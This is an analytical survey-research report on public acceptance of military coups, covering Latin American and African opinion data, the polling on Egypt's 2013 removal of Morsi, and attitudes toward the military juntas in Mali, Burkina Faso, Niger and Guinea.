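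*Do Remittances Contribute to Presidential Instability in Latin America?* (Acevedo 2023) found that people whose households receive money from relatives abroad were at least three percentage points more likely than others to justify a coup over crime or corruption. Acevedo argues that these families depend on the money for everyday spending, and that they want a quick change of government because crime and corruption force them to divert it to security or bribes.

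Some of Acevedo's results support this explanation. The gap between recipients and non-recipients is wider in countries with more murders and corruption, and it mostly disappears in the safest and least corrupt ones. But the explanation also implies a wider gap among people who have been victims of crime or feel unsafe, and he didn't find one. Families with a relative abroad may also differ from other families in ways the survey didn't measure. When he compared recipients only with similar non-recipients, the result held for crime but was weaker for corruption.

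### Age and memories of military rule

In Latin America and the Caribbean in 2021, 48% of people aged 18 to 25 thought corruption could justify a coup, compared with 26% of those over 65. The age gap was much smaller in Africa.

Evidence from the Americas doesn't fit well with Afrobarometer's suggestion that older Africans are less accepting of coups because they remember military rule. If such memories made people reject coups, acceptance in the Americas should have risen as the generation that held them died, but it fell. LAPOP's *The Pulse of Democracy in the Americas* (2023) also found that, after accounting for age, people who came of age after their country's return to democracy are more committed to it than older generations. People may become warier of coups as they grow older, whatever they lived through when young.

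Past coups may even make army rule more acceptable. Africa in Fact combined Afrobarometer's Round 9 interviews with a list of coups since 1950. Each successful coup in a country's past was associated with about 9% higher odds that a citizen would express greater approval of army rule. In Burkina Faso, which has had nine successful coups, the odds would be slightly more than double those in an otherwise similar country that had had none. If 20% of people approved of army rule in the country with none, about 36% would approve in the country with nine.

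The 9% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 18%, because it compares only 39 national histories. Failed coups had a smaller association that could have been due to chance. The estimates for successful and failed coups are too close together to support the conclusion in Africa in Fact that living under soldiers makes the difference. Causation may also run the other way, since officers may find it easier to seize power where the public already accepts army rule. Some people living under a junta may have been afraid to criticize it.

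A history of military rule does not have the same effect everywhere. Bell notes that Argentina, with its memories of a repressive dictatorship, had the lowest acceptance of a coup in response to corruption in 2010, at 21%. Guatemala had a similar past, but its figure was 53%.

### Poverty and government performance in Africa

Afrobarometer's *African insights 2024* linked falling support for democracy in Africa to corruption, poor elections and impunity more than to poverty. In another analysis of its 2021–2023 interviews, Afrobarometer argued that the problem was much more leaders who fail to provide democracy than citizens who don't want it.

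Africa in Fact's results also suggest that poverty matters little. With age, education and other characteristics held constant, neither poorer people nor people in poorer countries were more likely to approve of army rule.

Mattes and colleagues, using the more recent Round 10 data, put more weight on worsening ratings of government performance among people of all kinds. They also point to two other changes: groups that used to be strongly pro-democratic have lost more of their commitment than others, and many of those groups have shrunk.

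The two explanations would conflict only if worse ratings of the government came mainly from economic hardship. How people rate a government also depends on whom they hold responsible and how well they think it is doing. A farmer who often goes hungry may blame the drought, and a well-paid accountant may be furious about a stolen election. Ratings can also reflect the government's record on corruption.

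The evidence fits less well with the argument that people turn to the army because leaders provide too little democracy. Mattes and colleagues report that the share of people who think their country is a democracy and are satisfied with how it works has risen by three points since 2021/2023, recovering half of its earlier loss. If disappointment with the democracy they have were people's main reason, opposition to military rule might have started to recover too, but it has stayed at about two-thirds. However, attitudes may take longer than two years to respond.

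Both analyses explain support for democracy, which is different from acceptance of a takeover. Lupu and colleagues report that in the AmericasBarometer, the share of people who called democracy the best form of government held steady at about 68% between 2004 and 2012, while the share who would justify a coup over corruption fell from 52% to 39%. Support for democracy then dropped to 58% in 2016/17, but acceptance of a coup was 38%, no higher than in 2012.

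Support for democracy in Latin America has since recovered, reaching 65% of adults in the 2026 survey, according to OSV News. But Americas Quarterly reports that support for democratic norms and institutions hasn't grown with it. So even if corruption and bad elections are eroding Africans' support for democracy, they may not be making a takeover more acceptable. To find out, Afrobarometer would have to run the same analysis on its question about leaders who abuse power.

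### When people count a coup as democratic

Some people may see no conflict between democracy and a military takeover. The World Values Survey asks how essential it is to democracy that the army takes over when the government is incompetent. Kirsch and Welzel (2019), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, found that some people do count this as part of democracy, and they describe such views as authoritarian notions of democracy.

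These people can say they support democracy and still accept the removal of an elected government. They may think that a custodian who removes an incompetent president is doing what democracy requires. Incompetence is also a much looser condition than the abuse of power that Afrobarometer asks about.

Their views could help explain a puzzle in Cassell and colleagues' data. Among people who agreed most strongly that democracy is the best form of government, about 43% still justified a coup over crime or corruption, compared with 58% of those who disagreed most strongly. Some of the 43% might think the coup itself would be democratic, while others might think it undemocratic but better than living under criminals.

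Most people who value democracy seem to see army rule as its opposite. Using the World Values Survey, Cassell and colleagues found that people who considered it absolutely important to live in a democracy were 25 to 29 percentage points less likely to approve of army rule than people who considered it not at all important. However, the survey question was about government by the army rather than a single intervention.

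### Do grievances cause people to accept coups?

Crime and corruption may make people angry enough to turn to the army, but the same associations could appear in the surveys if people who already favored coups complained more. Someone who despises the president may report more corruption and also want soldiers to remove him. Both answers would then come from political loyalty rather than from anything officials had done.

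The surveys find almost no association between perceived corruption and calling a takeover justified. Either explanation would normally produce one, so neither has much support here. The question's wording may partly explain the result: respondents are asked to suppose that there is a lot of corruption, so their opinions of how much there really is may hardly affect their answers. Most respondents also think corruption is common, which leaves few people with the opposite view for comparison.

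Experience of bribery is better evidence that grievances matter. A police officer who demands money at a roadblock usually doesn't know what the driver thinks about coups, so the driver's support for coups is unlikely to have caused the demand. Bell quotes the political scientist Mitchell Seligson's concern that officials might favor the ruling party's friends and demand bribes from its opponents. If so, opposition to the government could explain both the bribes and the acceptance of a coup. People willing to tell an interviewer about bribes may also be more candid about coups.

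The association with fear of crime is harder to interpret. Living in a dangerous place may make people want soldiers in charge, but people who want forceful government may also be quicker to see danger. The small difference in support between crime victims and everyone else suggests that experience of crime doesn't fully explain the association. Reverse causation is at least as plausible for trust in the army, because people who want soldiers to take over have an obvious reason to say they trust the army.

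If growing insecurity made coups more acceptable, acceptance should have risen most where insecurity rose most. The appendices to Cassell and colleagues' article allow a rough check, because they show how each country's averages changed between its first and last survey in the study. In Venezuela, the average score for neighborhood insecurity rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, while the share justifying a coup fell by 6 points. In Jamaica, insecurity fell by 11 points and acceptance of a coup rose by 10. Across all 21 countries, the correlation between the two changes is about −0.2, not positive as expected. With so few countries, this doesn't rule out a modest effect, but it doesn't support a large one.

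In Ecuador, support for coups did not rise with trust in the army either. Between 2004 and 2014, Ecuadorians' average trust in the armed forces rose by 19 points, while the share who said a coup would be justified fell by 30 points. Over the same period, approval of the president rose by 30 points and support for the political system by 17. People who trust the army may see no reason for it to replace a government they are pleased with.

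Bribery is therefore the strongest candidate for a cause of support for takeovers, but even for bribery the evidence shows only an association. Experiments that randomly vary how a crisis is described avoid reverse causation.

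## Did most Egyptians back the army's removal of President Morsi in 2013?

Most Egyptians probably backed the removal in the first weeks. Support was between 60% and 73% in most polls from July and August 2013, although it was only 26% in one widely shared poll. By September Egyptians were about evenly split, and in April 2014, 54% said they favored the removal.

Most Afrobarometer and AmericasBarometer questions about coups are hypothetical. In Egypt, pollsters were already interviewing people when the army intervened, so respondents were judging a president they knew and soldiers who had just made them a promise. Brookings' *How Morsi Let Egyptians Down* notes that supporters and critics of the takeover each claimed to speak for a silent majority, but that neither could prove it.

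### Morsi's year in office

Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi, of the Muslim Brotherhood, in June 2012, sixteen months after mass protests drove out the longtime ruler Hosni Mubarak. Morsi narrowly won a runoff against Ahmed Shafik, a former air force commander and Mubarak's last prime minister. After Morsi's first hundred days, 78% approved of his performance, according to polling by the Egyptian research center Baseera. Osman, who runs Baseera, brings its polls together in *Public Attitudes on the Eve of Morsi's Fall* (2013).

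In November 2012 Morsi issued a decree that expanded his powers and stopped judges from challenging him. He later withdrew it, but many analysts date his decline from that month. Gallup's *Egyptians' Views of Government Crashed Before Overthrow* reports that confidence in the national government fell from 57% around the time of the decree to 29% in mid-June 2013, when 69% disapproved of the country's leadership. Baseera found that approval of Morsi fell from about 42% at the end of May to 32% at the end of June, and that only 25% would have re-elected him.

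That spring a campaign called Tamarod ("rebellion") gathered signatures for an early presidential election and called for demonstrations on 30 June, a year after Morsi took office. Very large crowds turned out. On 1 July the army gave Morsi 48 hours to resolve the crisis, and on 3 July it arrested him, suspended the constitution and presented what D3 Systems' *After the Coup* calls a "road map" to a new political future. General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the defense minister, led the takeover, and a senior judge, Adly Mansour, became interim president. The takeover was a custodial seizure because the new government promised a new constitution and a more inclusive democracy.

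Morsi's supporters occupied two squares for weeks. Security forces violently broke up both sit-ins on 14 August, the date given in Lavi and Shamni's *In Egypt, Public Campaign Against Obama, U.S* (2013). By the following spring, the authorities had arrested thousands of Brotherhood supporters and hundreds had died, according to Daily Sabah's *In Egypt, poll finds slim majority back Sisi* (2014).

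### What the pollsters found

Poll results on Morsi conflicted even before the crisis. Pew Research Center's *Egyptians Increasingly Glum* (2013) found that 53% of Egyptians viewed him favorably and 43% unfavorably in March 2013. Zogby Research Services' *After Tahrir* (2013) found that only 27% considered him credible as a leader a few weeks later. The questions differed, and a person can like a president without finding him credible, but a 26-point gap within weeks suggests that the two firms also reached rather different people.

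Zogby also asked about "the military temporarily assuming control", which is close to the definition of a custodial seizure. In April and May, 44% supported it and 56% opposed it. In the same survey, 94% had confidence in the army, so at least half of respondents trusted the army but didn't want it to take over. In Latin America, trust in the army goes with acceptance of coups, but nearly all Egyptians had that trust, so it can't explain why some wanted the army to act and others didn't.

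The later polls come from six organizations. D3 Systems, an American survey firm, published its telephone results, and *After the Coup* (Brezinski, Rae and Solomon, 2014) gives the exact questions. YouGov polled online in early July and again in August, and its *Six out of ten support the removal of President Mohammed Morsi* reports the August results. Osman released Baseera's July figures in *Baseera public opinion poll on sympathy towards pro-Morsi demonstrations*, and Egypt Independent's *Opinion poll* gives the sample and dates. Daily News Egypt published Zogby's July results in *Attitudes in the Post-Tamarod, Post-Morsi Era*, and The National published the September results in *Narrow majority of Egyptians oppose military's Morsi ouster, poll finds*. The 26% figure comes from a poll by the Egyptian Center for Media Studies and Public Opinion, which Middle East Monitor (2013) reported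 in English. The last poll is from Pew Research Center's *One Year after Morsi's Ouster, Divides Persist on El-Sisi, Muslim Brotherhood* (2014).

| Pollster | Dates | Method and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3–23 March 2013 | Face to face, 1,000 | Opinion of Morsi | 53% favorable, 43% unfavorable |
| Zogby | 4 April–12 May 2013 | Face to face, 5,029 | "The military temporarily assuming control" | 44% support, 56% oppose |
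| D3 Systems | 27 June–1 July 2013 | Telephone, 501 | Whether an armed forces takeover would be good or bad for Egypt | 70% good, 25% bad |
| YouGov | 3–7 July 2013 | Online, 1,007 | Removal of Morsi as president | 60% support |
| D3 Systems | 5–8 July 2013 | Telephone, 500 | The armed forces' action to remove Morsi | 73% support, 26% oppose |
| Egyptian Center | Reported 11 July 2013 | "Random sample", size not given | Removal of Morsi | 26% support, 63% oppose |
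| Baseera | 20–21 July 2013 | Telephone, 2,214 | Sympathy with the pro-Morsi demonstrations | 20% sympathetic, 71% not |
| Zogby | Second half of July 2013 | Face to face, 5,042 | Confidence in the army | 93% confident |
| YouGov | 5–25 August 2013 | Online, 898 | Removal of Morsi | 60% support, 31% oppose |
| Zogby | 16–28 September 2013 | Interviews, 1,405 | Whether the army was right to depose Morsi | 46% right, 51% wrong |
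| Pew | 10–29 April 2014 | Face to face, 1,000 | "The military's removal of Mohamed Morsi from power" | 54% favor, 43% oppose |

Several of these results don't measure support for the removal. A person who thought the army was wrong could still be tired of the sit-ins, so Baseera's 71% doesn't mean that 71% supported the takeover. Confidence in the army doesn't show approval of the takeover either, since Zogby found it in July among both secular Egyptians and Islamists who wanted Morsi back.

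Who sponsored the polls doesn't explain why their results differ. Al Aan, a television channel based in Dubai, paid for YouGov's July poll, and Zogby did its September poll for a forum in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates was among the new government's main foreign backers, yet Zogby's result was less favorable than any other except the Egyptian Center's. However, Zogby's poll took two months to appear, and the website that published it gave no reason for the delay.

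### The poll that found 63% against

The Egyptian Center's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Middle East Monitor's report doesn't give the number of people interviewed, the dates, or the method. It mentions a "credibility rate" of more than 95%, which may be a garbled reference to the usual 95% confidence level. That would not show that the sample was fair. ISPU's *Truth as Victim*, a commentary written as the figures spread online, asks who conducted the poll, how they did it, and what other evidence there was to compare it with.

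At the end of June, only 32% of Baseera's respondents approved of Morsi's performance. If 63% really opposed his removal two weeks later, about half of those opponents must have been people who did not approve of him. This is possible, since people can defend an elected president they dislike. But Gallup's June figures were about as bad for Morsi as Baseera's, and neither YouGov nor D3 Systems found nearly as many people who opposed his removal without approving of him.

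As a check, the center compared opposition to the coup with the vote for the constitution in the December 2012 referendum. The two were about equal, and it inferred that Morsi had kept his support. But turnout in that referendum was only 33%, so the roughly 64% of voters who voted yes were about a fifth of the electorate. Pew found that 49% of all adults favored the constitution in March 2013, and Zogby's spring survey found that only 30% did. A sample that matched the referendum result would therefore contain far too many of Morsi's supporters.

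The center's regional pattern is more believable. It found more opposition to the coup in Upper Egypt, in the south, than in Cairo (83% to 53%). Baseera disagreed with the center about the overall level of opposition, but it also found Upper Egypt the most sympathetic to the pro-Morsi protests.

The center's later polls changed little. Middle East Monitor's *Study shows opposition to Morsi ouster rises to 69%* (2013) reported 69% opposition in August, and its *Most Egyptians favour Morsi return as president* (2013) reported in December that 68% wanted him back and 18% supported his removal. Four months later, Pew found three times as much support for the removal. The center's figures deserve very little weight because so little is known about how it worked.

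### Who supported the removal?

YouGov's August poll divides respondents by how they had voted in the 2012 runoff:

| Vote in the 2012 runoff | View of the removal | Called it "a coup" | Wanted a civilian government in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morsi | About 60% oppose | About 60% | 80% |
| Shafik | 95% support | 1% | 43% |
| Did not vote | 81% support | Not published | Not published |

Support for the takeover was at least 55 points higher among Shafik's voters than among Morsi's. That gap was much larger than any Pew found in 2014 between rich and poor or young and old. More than half of Morsi's voters said things had been improving in the months before the takeover, compared with 10% of Shafik's.

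Party loyalty only partly explains these views. Around four in ten of Morsi's voters did not oppose his removal. Some had probably voted for him only to keep out a candidate from the old regime. Among people who had voted for neither candidate, and so had no defeat to resent, four in five favored the removal.

Supporters of the Freedom and Justice Party, the Brotherhood's political arm, unanimously called the army's action incorrect, according to extracts from Zogby's September report published on the blog The Arabist (2013). Almost two-thirds of other Egyptians backed the takeover, but a large minority of them, perhaps a third, did not.

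In Pew's 2014 survey, 71% of the poorest respondents favored the removal, compared with 50% of the richest. Supporters of the removal preferred a leader "with a strong hand" to democratic government by 55% to 42%, while its opponents preferred democracy by 68% to 30%. The Brotherhood's sympathizers had reason to value elections, since the Brotherhood had won the last ones.

### A revolution or a coup?

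Most Egyptians who supported the takeover did not think of it as a coup. In YouGov's July poll, two-thirds called it a revolution and 27% a military coup, and 76% said the army had carried out the popular will. When D3 Systems asked whether it was a military coup, 34% said yes and 64% said no. In August, YouGov offered a choice between "a coup" and "an attempt to rescue the country", and about 60% chose the latter. That wording probably favors the army, since someone could believe it was both.

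An Egyptian asked in May 2013 whether "a military coup" would be justified could have answered "never", then supported the army in July without seeing a contradiction, because she believed the army had helped a revolution. Polls about hypothetical coups may therefore understate how many people will accept a real one when the custodian successfully presents it as something else.

Many Egyptians who supported Morsi's removal thought he had been elected fairly. In YouGov's July sample, 70% said the 2012 election had been free and fair and 60% supported removing him, so at least 30% held both views. Their complaint was about what he did in office. In the full sample, 80% said his government had failed to keep its campaign promises and 57% called it corrupt. Still, 58% preferred a government chosen in free elections, while 21% preferred a strong leader even if unelected.

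### How long did people want the army to stay?

In August, YouGov asked who should be in charge a year later. About 60% wanted a civilian government and about 30% wanted the army. Shafik's voters were the exception, with 54% wanting the army still in charge.

In Zogby's July poll, almost two-thirds of Egyptians were waiting to see whether the interim government would deliver the promised new constitution and more inclusive democracy. Most Egyptians supported the removal at that point, so many must have done so without being sure that the government would keep its word.

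Most Egyptians did not consider civilian control of the army a high priority before or after the takeover. In Pew's surveys, 27% called it very important in 2013 and 26% did in 2014. Over the same period, the share who put stability ahead of democracy rose from 43% to 54%. During the 2014 survey, Sisi was running for president and almost certain to win, and 54% viewed him favorably.

### Signatures and crowds

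Tamarod claimed to have collected 22 million signatures against Morsi, which would have been 43% of Egypt's roughly 51 million registered voters. Baseera found in late June that 39% of Egyptians supported the campaign, and Zogby found in July that 39% had confidence in it. That share of registered voters is about 20 million people. To reach 22 million without duplicates, Tamarod would have needed signatures from every supporter and about two million other people.

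The best evidence for Tamarod's claim of 22 million signatures is YouGov's July poll, in which 42% of men and 49% of women said they had signed the petition. But the poll's respondents were internet users, and support for Tamarod was ten points higher in cities than in the country as a whole. Some respondents may also have falsely claimed to have signed once the campaign had won. Tamarod probably collected many millions of signatures, but 22 million looks too high.

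The claims about crowd sizes are much wilder. According to Ahram Online's *One Million pro-Morsi Protesters, 30 Million Opponents in 1432 July Demos* (2013), the International Development Center, which publishes an index of Egyptian protests, counted 30 million opponents of Morsi and one million supporters at protests in July. The Egyptian Center claimed that fewer than 5.5 million people attended anti-Morsi events and 26 million attended pro-Morsi ones.

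Neither total is plausible as a number of different people. In Baseera's June poll, 30% of Egyptians said they intended to join the demonstrations on 30 June, which would be about 15 million people if they all went. The real figure was probably well below that, because people often don't do what they tell pollsters they will. About 10 million voters, or 20%, sympathized with the pro-Morsi protests in July, but most sympathizers of any cause stay at home. Good Authority's *What is the Egyptian anti-coup movement protesting for* puts that summer's rallies at tens of thousands of people, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Adding up attendance at hundreds of events would inflate either total, because someone who marched on ten days would be counted ten times.

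Even accurate crowd figures would be a poor guide to public opinion. By spring 2014, after mass arrests and a trial in which a court sentenced 529 protesters to death, the largest anti-coup rallies rarely drew more than a thousand people, according to Good Authority. But in a Pew survey that April, 43% of Egyptians said they opposed Morsi's removal.

Morsi's supporters have also argued that the protests were manufactured, and that the army and Gulf governments hostile to the Brotherhood secretly supported Tamarod. Such help would matter a great deal for judging the generals' motives and whether they answered a popular demand or helped to create one. It could also explain how a new campaign spread so quickly. It explains much less well what people told Gallup and Baseera in their homes and on the telephone, because confidence in Morsi's government began to fall months before Tamarod's petition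 existed. In addition, only 40% of Egyptians viewed Tamarod favorably in 2014, so at least 14% backed the removal without having a good opinion of the campaign that had called for it.

### How large was the majority, and how long did it last?

The credible figures for support in early July are YouGov's 60% and D3 Systems' 73%. Internet and telephone samples miss the poor, which in Egypt probably made them understate support. Pew found that the poorest people were the most favorable to the removal, and in Baseera's July poll university graduates were more sympathetic to the pro-Morsi protests than people with little schooling (26% to 18%). But such samples may also miss people in Upper Egypt, where Morsi was more popular.

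YouGov's July sample also had too few women. In it, 67% of women and 58% of men supported the removal, but the overall figure was 60%, which is possible only if roughly a quarter of the respondents were women. An even balance would have raised the total to 62% or 63%.

The August sample seems to have included too many Morsi voters. Since 95% of Shafik's voters and 81% of non-voters were in favor, overall support could be as low as 60% only if at least a third of the sample, and probably 40% to 50%, had voted for Morsi. Morsi won the votes of about 26% of registered voters, Shafik won about 24%, and the other half did not cast a valid vote for either. Applying YouGov's percentages to that electorate gives support of about 70%, close to D3 Systems' estimate. The adjustment is rough, because people misremember their votes and internet users who abstained may differ from other abstainers.

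Fear of the new rulers can't account for these numbers, because D3 Systems found 70% in favor of a takeover in the days before it happened. The rise to 73% afterwards is well within sampling error, and the questions were different. In the same survey, the share who called the economic situation good rose from 30% to 55% in about a week, far too fast for the economy to have improved that much. The firm had changed its mix of mobile and landline calls and begun matching interviewers to respondents by sex, which may explain some of the jump, but much of it was probably relief. For early July, 60% to 75% seems a reasonable estimate of support for the removal.

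It is less clear how long that majority had existed. Zogby's spring survey asked about several possible next steps, and 44% supported temporary military control while 87% wanted "a real national dialogue". By late June Morsi had lost more support and a confrontation was days away. Support for a takeover probably grew in those two months, but the change of pollster and wording makes it impossible to say by how much.

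Much of the enthusiasm had gone by September. Zogby's polls are the best evidence of this because they were taken in both July and September. Confidence in the army fell from 93% to 70%, and 46% thought the country was worse off since the takeover, while 35% thought it was better off. The August killings are the most obvious cause, and confidence fell most steeply among the Brotherhood's supporters. YouGov's 60% figure for August combines responses from before and after the killings.

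Supporters of the Freedom and Justice Party also rose from 24% of respondents in July to 34% in September. They all opposed the removal, so if the party had stayed at 24% and everyone else had answered as they did, about half of Egyptians would have called the removal correct rather than 46%. The killings may have won the party sympathy, but Zogby's September sample was also much smaller than its July one and could have included more of the party's supporters by chance. The gap between 46% and 51% is itself about as large as chance could produce in a sample of 1,405. In Truthout's *Using and Abusing Polls*, Zogby objected to commentators who had treated the results as good news for the Brotherhood even though half of his respondents wanted to ban it from politics.

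Pew's 54% from April 2014 has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so actual support could have been anywhere from about 50% to 58%. By then the government had outlawed the Brotherhood and was jailing its members, so opponents of the removal had good reason to be careful with a stranger who came to the door asking about Morsi. None of these polls used a list experiment, so we can't tell from them how many people hid their views.

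Fear did not stop many respondents from criticizing the authorities. While 43% opposed the removal, 63% of all respondents said the government did not respect personal freedoms, as did 53% of those who favored the removal. But fear would have made people hide opposition far more often than support. If one opponent in ten had pretended to be in favor, true support would have been about 49%. The evidence for the spring of 2014 therefore fits a country divided roughly in half, with between 45% and 55% supporting the removal.

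## How popular are the Sahel's military rulers, and do people answer pollsters freely?

Mali's military rulers appear to be very popular. In 2022, 78% of Malians told interviewers they supported government by the army, and in a 2024 poll nine in ten said the country was going in the right direction. The evidence from Burkina Faso is more mixed, and the best evidence from Niger dates from before its coup. All three juntas punish critics, so some of the people who said they approved of army rule probably didn't. When researchers in Tunisia used a method that concealed individual answers, they found about half as much support for the army as when they asked directly. The gap in the Sahel could be smaller or larger.

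### Mali

Soldiers overthrew Mali's President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020, after mass protests over corruption, an electoral crisis and the state's failure to contain jihadist violence. Yekple and Mitkov report that the soldiers claimed to be answering popular demands to end misrule and insecurity. Officers staged a second coup in May 2021, and Colonel Assimi Goïta became transitional president. According to Africa in Fact, large demonstrations in support of the army followed the takeovers in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger.

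The share of Malians who told Afrobarometer they rejected military rule fell from 70% in 2020, before the first coup, to 18% in July 2022.

Accounts of this collapse differ because they start in different years. Afrobarometer's 2024 report gives a 40-point fall over a decade, which implies that 58% of Malians rejected military rule in 2013. But by 2020 the figure had risen to 70%, so it fell 52 points between the last survey before the coups and the first one after them. The collapse therefore did not follow a long decline in opposition to army rule, which was higher shortly before the army took over than in 2013.

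The measured decline in support for democracy also depends on the starting year. The share of Malians who preferred democracy to any other system rose from 62% in 2013 to 75% in 2014, then fell to 39% by 2022. That is a drop of 23 points from 2013, or 36 points from 2014, the starting year used in a report by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

Most Malians who supported military government opposed rule by one person. Afrobarometer's *Le soutien à la démocratie au Mali faiblit-il* (2024) found that 78% supported military government and 68% rejected one-person rule, so at least 46% held both views. Perhaps they thought the army governed collectively, or expected it to give up power.

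Malians also rated the government's performance much higher after the coups. The share who said it was doing well at preventing or resolving violent conflict rose from 27% to 58%, and the share who thought corruption was getting worse fell from 76% to 21%. Yet Afrobarometer points out that the number of violent incidents recorded by ACLED, a conflict-monitoring project, had hardly changed.

Malians' opinion of the junta's record had improved further by late 2024, when Afrobarometer conducted Round 10. Only 25% thought the government was handling violent conflict badly, down from 40% in 2022, and 25% said they often felt unsafe at home or in their neighborhood. The "nine in ten" figure comes from that year's Mali-Mètre, a poll series the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung has run since 2012. SenePlus' *Comment le régime militaire mobilise l'histoire et les émotions populaires au Mali*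 contrasts that figure with Malians' worsening economic situation and cites the World Bank's view that the junta was struggling to provide public services. Rising living standards therefore can't explain the optimism.

### Burkina Faso

Soldiers overthrew Burkina Faso's elected government on 24 January 2022, saying it had failed to improve security. *Civilian support for military coups is rising in parts of Africa* (García Rivero, 2023) describes an attack two months earlier as the coup's trigger. Other officers overthrew the first junta on 30 September, and Captain Ibrahim Traoré has ruled since then.

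Burkinabè had been under military rule for eight months when they were surveyed. A table in Afrobarometer's 2024 report makes the survey appear to precede Burkina Faso's first coup because it misprints the coup's date as January 2024. CDD-Ghana (2025), a research center that helps coordinate Afrobarometer, gives the correct year.

The interviews ran from 20 September to 12 October 2022, according to Afrobarometer's *Résumé des résultats* (2024), so some people answered under the first junta and others under the second. Overall, 25% rejected military rule, down from 61% or 62% in 2011/2013. Afrobarometer's report gives the fall as 37 points and allAfrica's version of the same findings gives 36, a difference that may come from rounding. Because this comparison spans a decade, it can't show whether opinion changed as suddenly as in Mali.

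The share of Burkinabè who named security among their country's three most important problems rose from 15% in 2017 to about 84% in 2022.

Few people rejected army rule, but allAfrica's *Young Burkinabè Voice Dissatisfaction With Their Country's Direction, Government's Performance* reports that most young Burkinabè in the same survey said the country was going in the wrong direction. A person could want soldiers in government and still think the ones then in charge were failing. The officers who took over on 30 September therefore only had to persuade the public that they would govern better than the soldiers they replaced.

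Later assessments of the country disagree. CDD-Ghana describes escalating violence, declining trust in the government and, citing Afrobarometer data, less confidence in the junta's ability to deal with security and the economy. The BTI, an index of political and economic change published by Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung, records some progress on security and the economy between 2023 and 2025, but a sharp decline in democratic governance. Both could be right if they cover different months or regions. The disagreement could also reflect the difficulty of measuring anything in a country where large areas are unsafe for researchers.

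The junta's promise to leave has become much weaker. In May 2024 it extended the transition by five years, which rules out elections before July 2029. In spring 2026 Traoré told reporters that "people need to forget about democracy", according to Semafor's *Sahel coups push Africa to top of global democratic declines, report finds* (2026).

Some residents of Ouagadougou, the capital, seem to agree with him. They told a reporter there was no time for democracy because fighting terrorist groups and rebuilding the economy had to come first, allAfrica reported in June 2026. The argument for an open-ended emergency still has supporters after four years of army rule, but these remarks can't show how many, since a reporter chose the speakers and all of them lived under a government that punishes dissent.

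### Niger and Guinea

In July 2023 Niger's soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum. They too blamed the civilian government for the security situation, but earlier polling does not suggest that the public was desperate for the army to step in. In June 2022, 33% of Nigeriens named security among the three biggest problems, up from 11% previously but far below the share in Burkina Faso. The share who thought the government was handling crime badly had recently fallen by five points. Niger also had the fifth-highest satisfaction with the way democracy worked among the 39 countries in Afrobarometer's survey.

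In Gabon, where the army seized power a month after Niger's did, satisfaction was the lowest, at 7%. Satisfaction was evidently a poor predictor of where the next coup would happen.

Only 44% of Nigeriens rejected military rule before the coup, and younger people were less likely to reject it than older ones. An army that took power could expect many people to be open to military rule. The demonstrations after the coup can't show whether any of the 44% changed their minds.

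Guinea's coup leaders gave a different justification, citing corruption and poverty. President Alpha Condé had pushed through a referendum that reset his term limits, then run for a third term in 2020 amid protests and lethal crackdowns. Special forces under Colonel Mamady Doumbouya removed him in September 2021. A year later, only 14% of Guineans named security among the top problems.

In the same survey, 68% of Guineans accepted a takeover against leaders who abuse their power and 58% rejected military rule, so at least 26% held both views. In Mali, 82% accepted such a takeover and 18% rejected military rule, so the two groups may not overlap. Many Guineans accepted the removal of a president without wanting the army to govern, which is what custodians ask of the public. Most Malians were also willing to accept a military government.

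### Why did opinion turn towards the army?

The soldiers themselves cite insecurity as the explanation. Africa in Fact supports this with its finding that preference for democracy was generally lower in countries where more people thought the government was handling violent conflict badly. García Rivero analysed surveys from 37 countries and also attributes support for military rule in sub-Saharan Africa mainly to poor government performance, including the failure to stop jihadist groups. He found that authoritarian values mattered more in North Africa.

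Mali does not fit this explanation well. In 2022, 40% of Malians thought the government was handling violent conflict badly, which was below the average for the continent, yet Mali had the lowest preference for democracy. This is probably because Malians were by then rating the junta, and satisfaction with its record may have made them less interested in democracy. Before the coups, dissatisfaction with an elected government could have had the same effect.

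Mali's regional figures are harder to reconcile with a simple link between violence and support for soldiers. In 2022, people in the three northern regions closest to the war, Gao, Kidal and Tombouctou, were less likely to say the government was handling violent conflict well (31%, compared with 58% nationally and 72% in Sikasso, in the south). They were also more likely to prefer democracy (67%, compared with 39% nationally).

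Northerners may differ from other Malians for reasons that have little to do with recent violence, including a long history of rebellion against the state. Their confidence in the government's handling of conflict had also risen, from 12% in 2020, though insecurity kept interviewers out of Kidal that year. But support for democracy was highest in the north, and it should have been lowest there if direct experience of insecurity were the main reason people turned to the army. Fear of a threat to the whole country may matter more than danger where people live.

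Rejection of military rule fell sharply in Guinea too, according to Africa in Fact, although few Guineans considered security a major problem. Insecurity therefore isn't a necessary condition for such a decline.

#### France and ECOWAS

Anger at France, the former colonial power in all four countries, is another common explanation. French troops had fought armed groups in northern Mali since 2013 without ending the war, and they left in August 2022 at the junta's request. Russian mercenaries had begun working alongside Malian forces in late 2021. Adou (2025), in *Malians welcome influence of Russia, China, and AES*, reports what 1,200 Malians thought of various foreign powers and organizations in late 2024:

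| Country or organization | See its influence as positive | See its influence as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88% | 6% |
| Alliance of Sahelian States (AES) | 82% | 5% |
| China | 79% | 11% |
| African Union | 42% | 34% |
| United States | 40% | 36% |
| European Union | 30% | 47% |
| ECOWAS | 18% | 70% |
| France | 9% | 86% |

Malians were hostile to France and to ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, the two that the junta had quarreled with most. They were not hostile to foreigners in general, or even to all Western countries, since opinion of the United States was about evenly divided. The junta may have gained support by confronting France and ECOWAS because people already disliked them, or people may have come to dislike them because the junta kept criticizing them. A single survey after four years of army rule can't distinguish between these explanations.

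The sanctions ECOWAS imposed after the coups may have rallied people behind the juntas. A trader who loses business because of a closed border may blame the governments that closed it rather than the soldiers whose coup prompted the closure. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger formed the AES as an alternative to ECOWAS and announced in early 2024 that they were leaving the bloc. More than eight in ten Malians knew of the change, and overwhelming majorities of them approved of leaving and expected the AES to improve security, according to Afrobarometer's *Les Maliens approuvent la sortie de leur pays de la CEDEAO* (2025).

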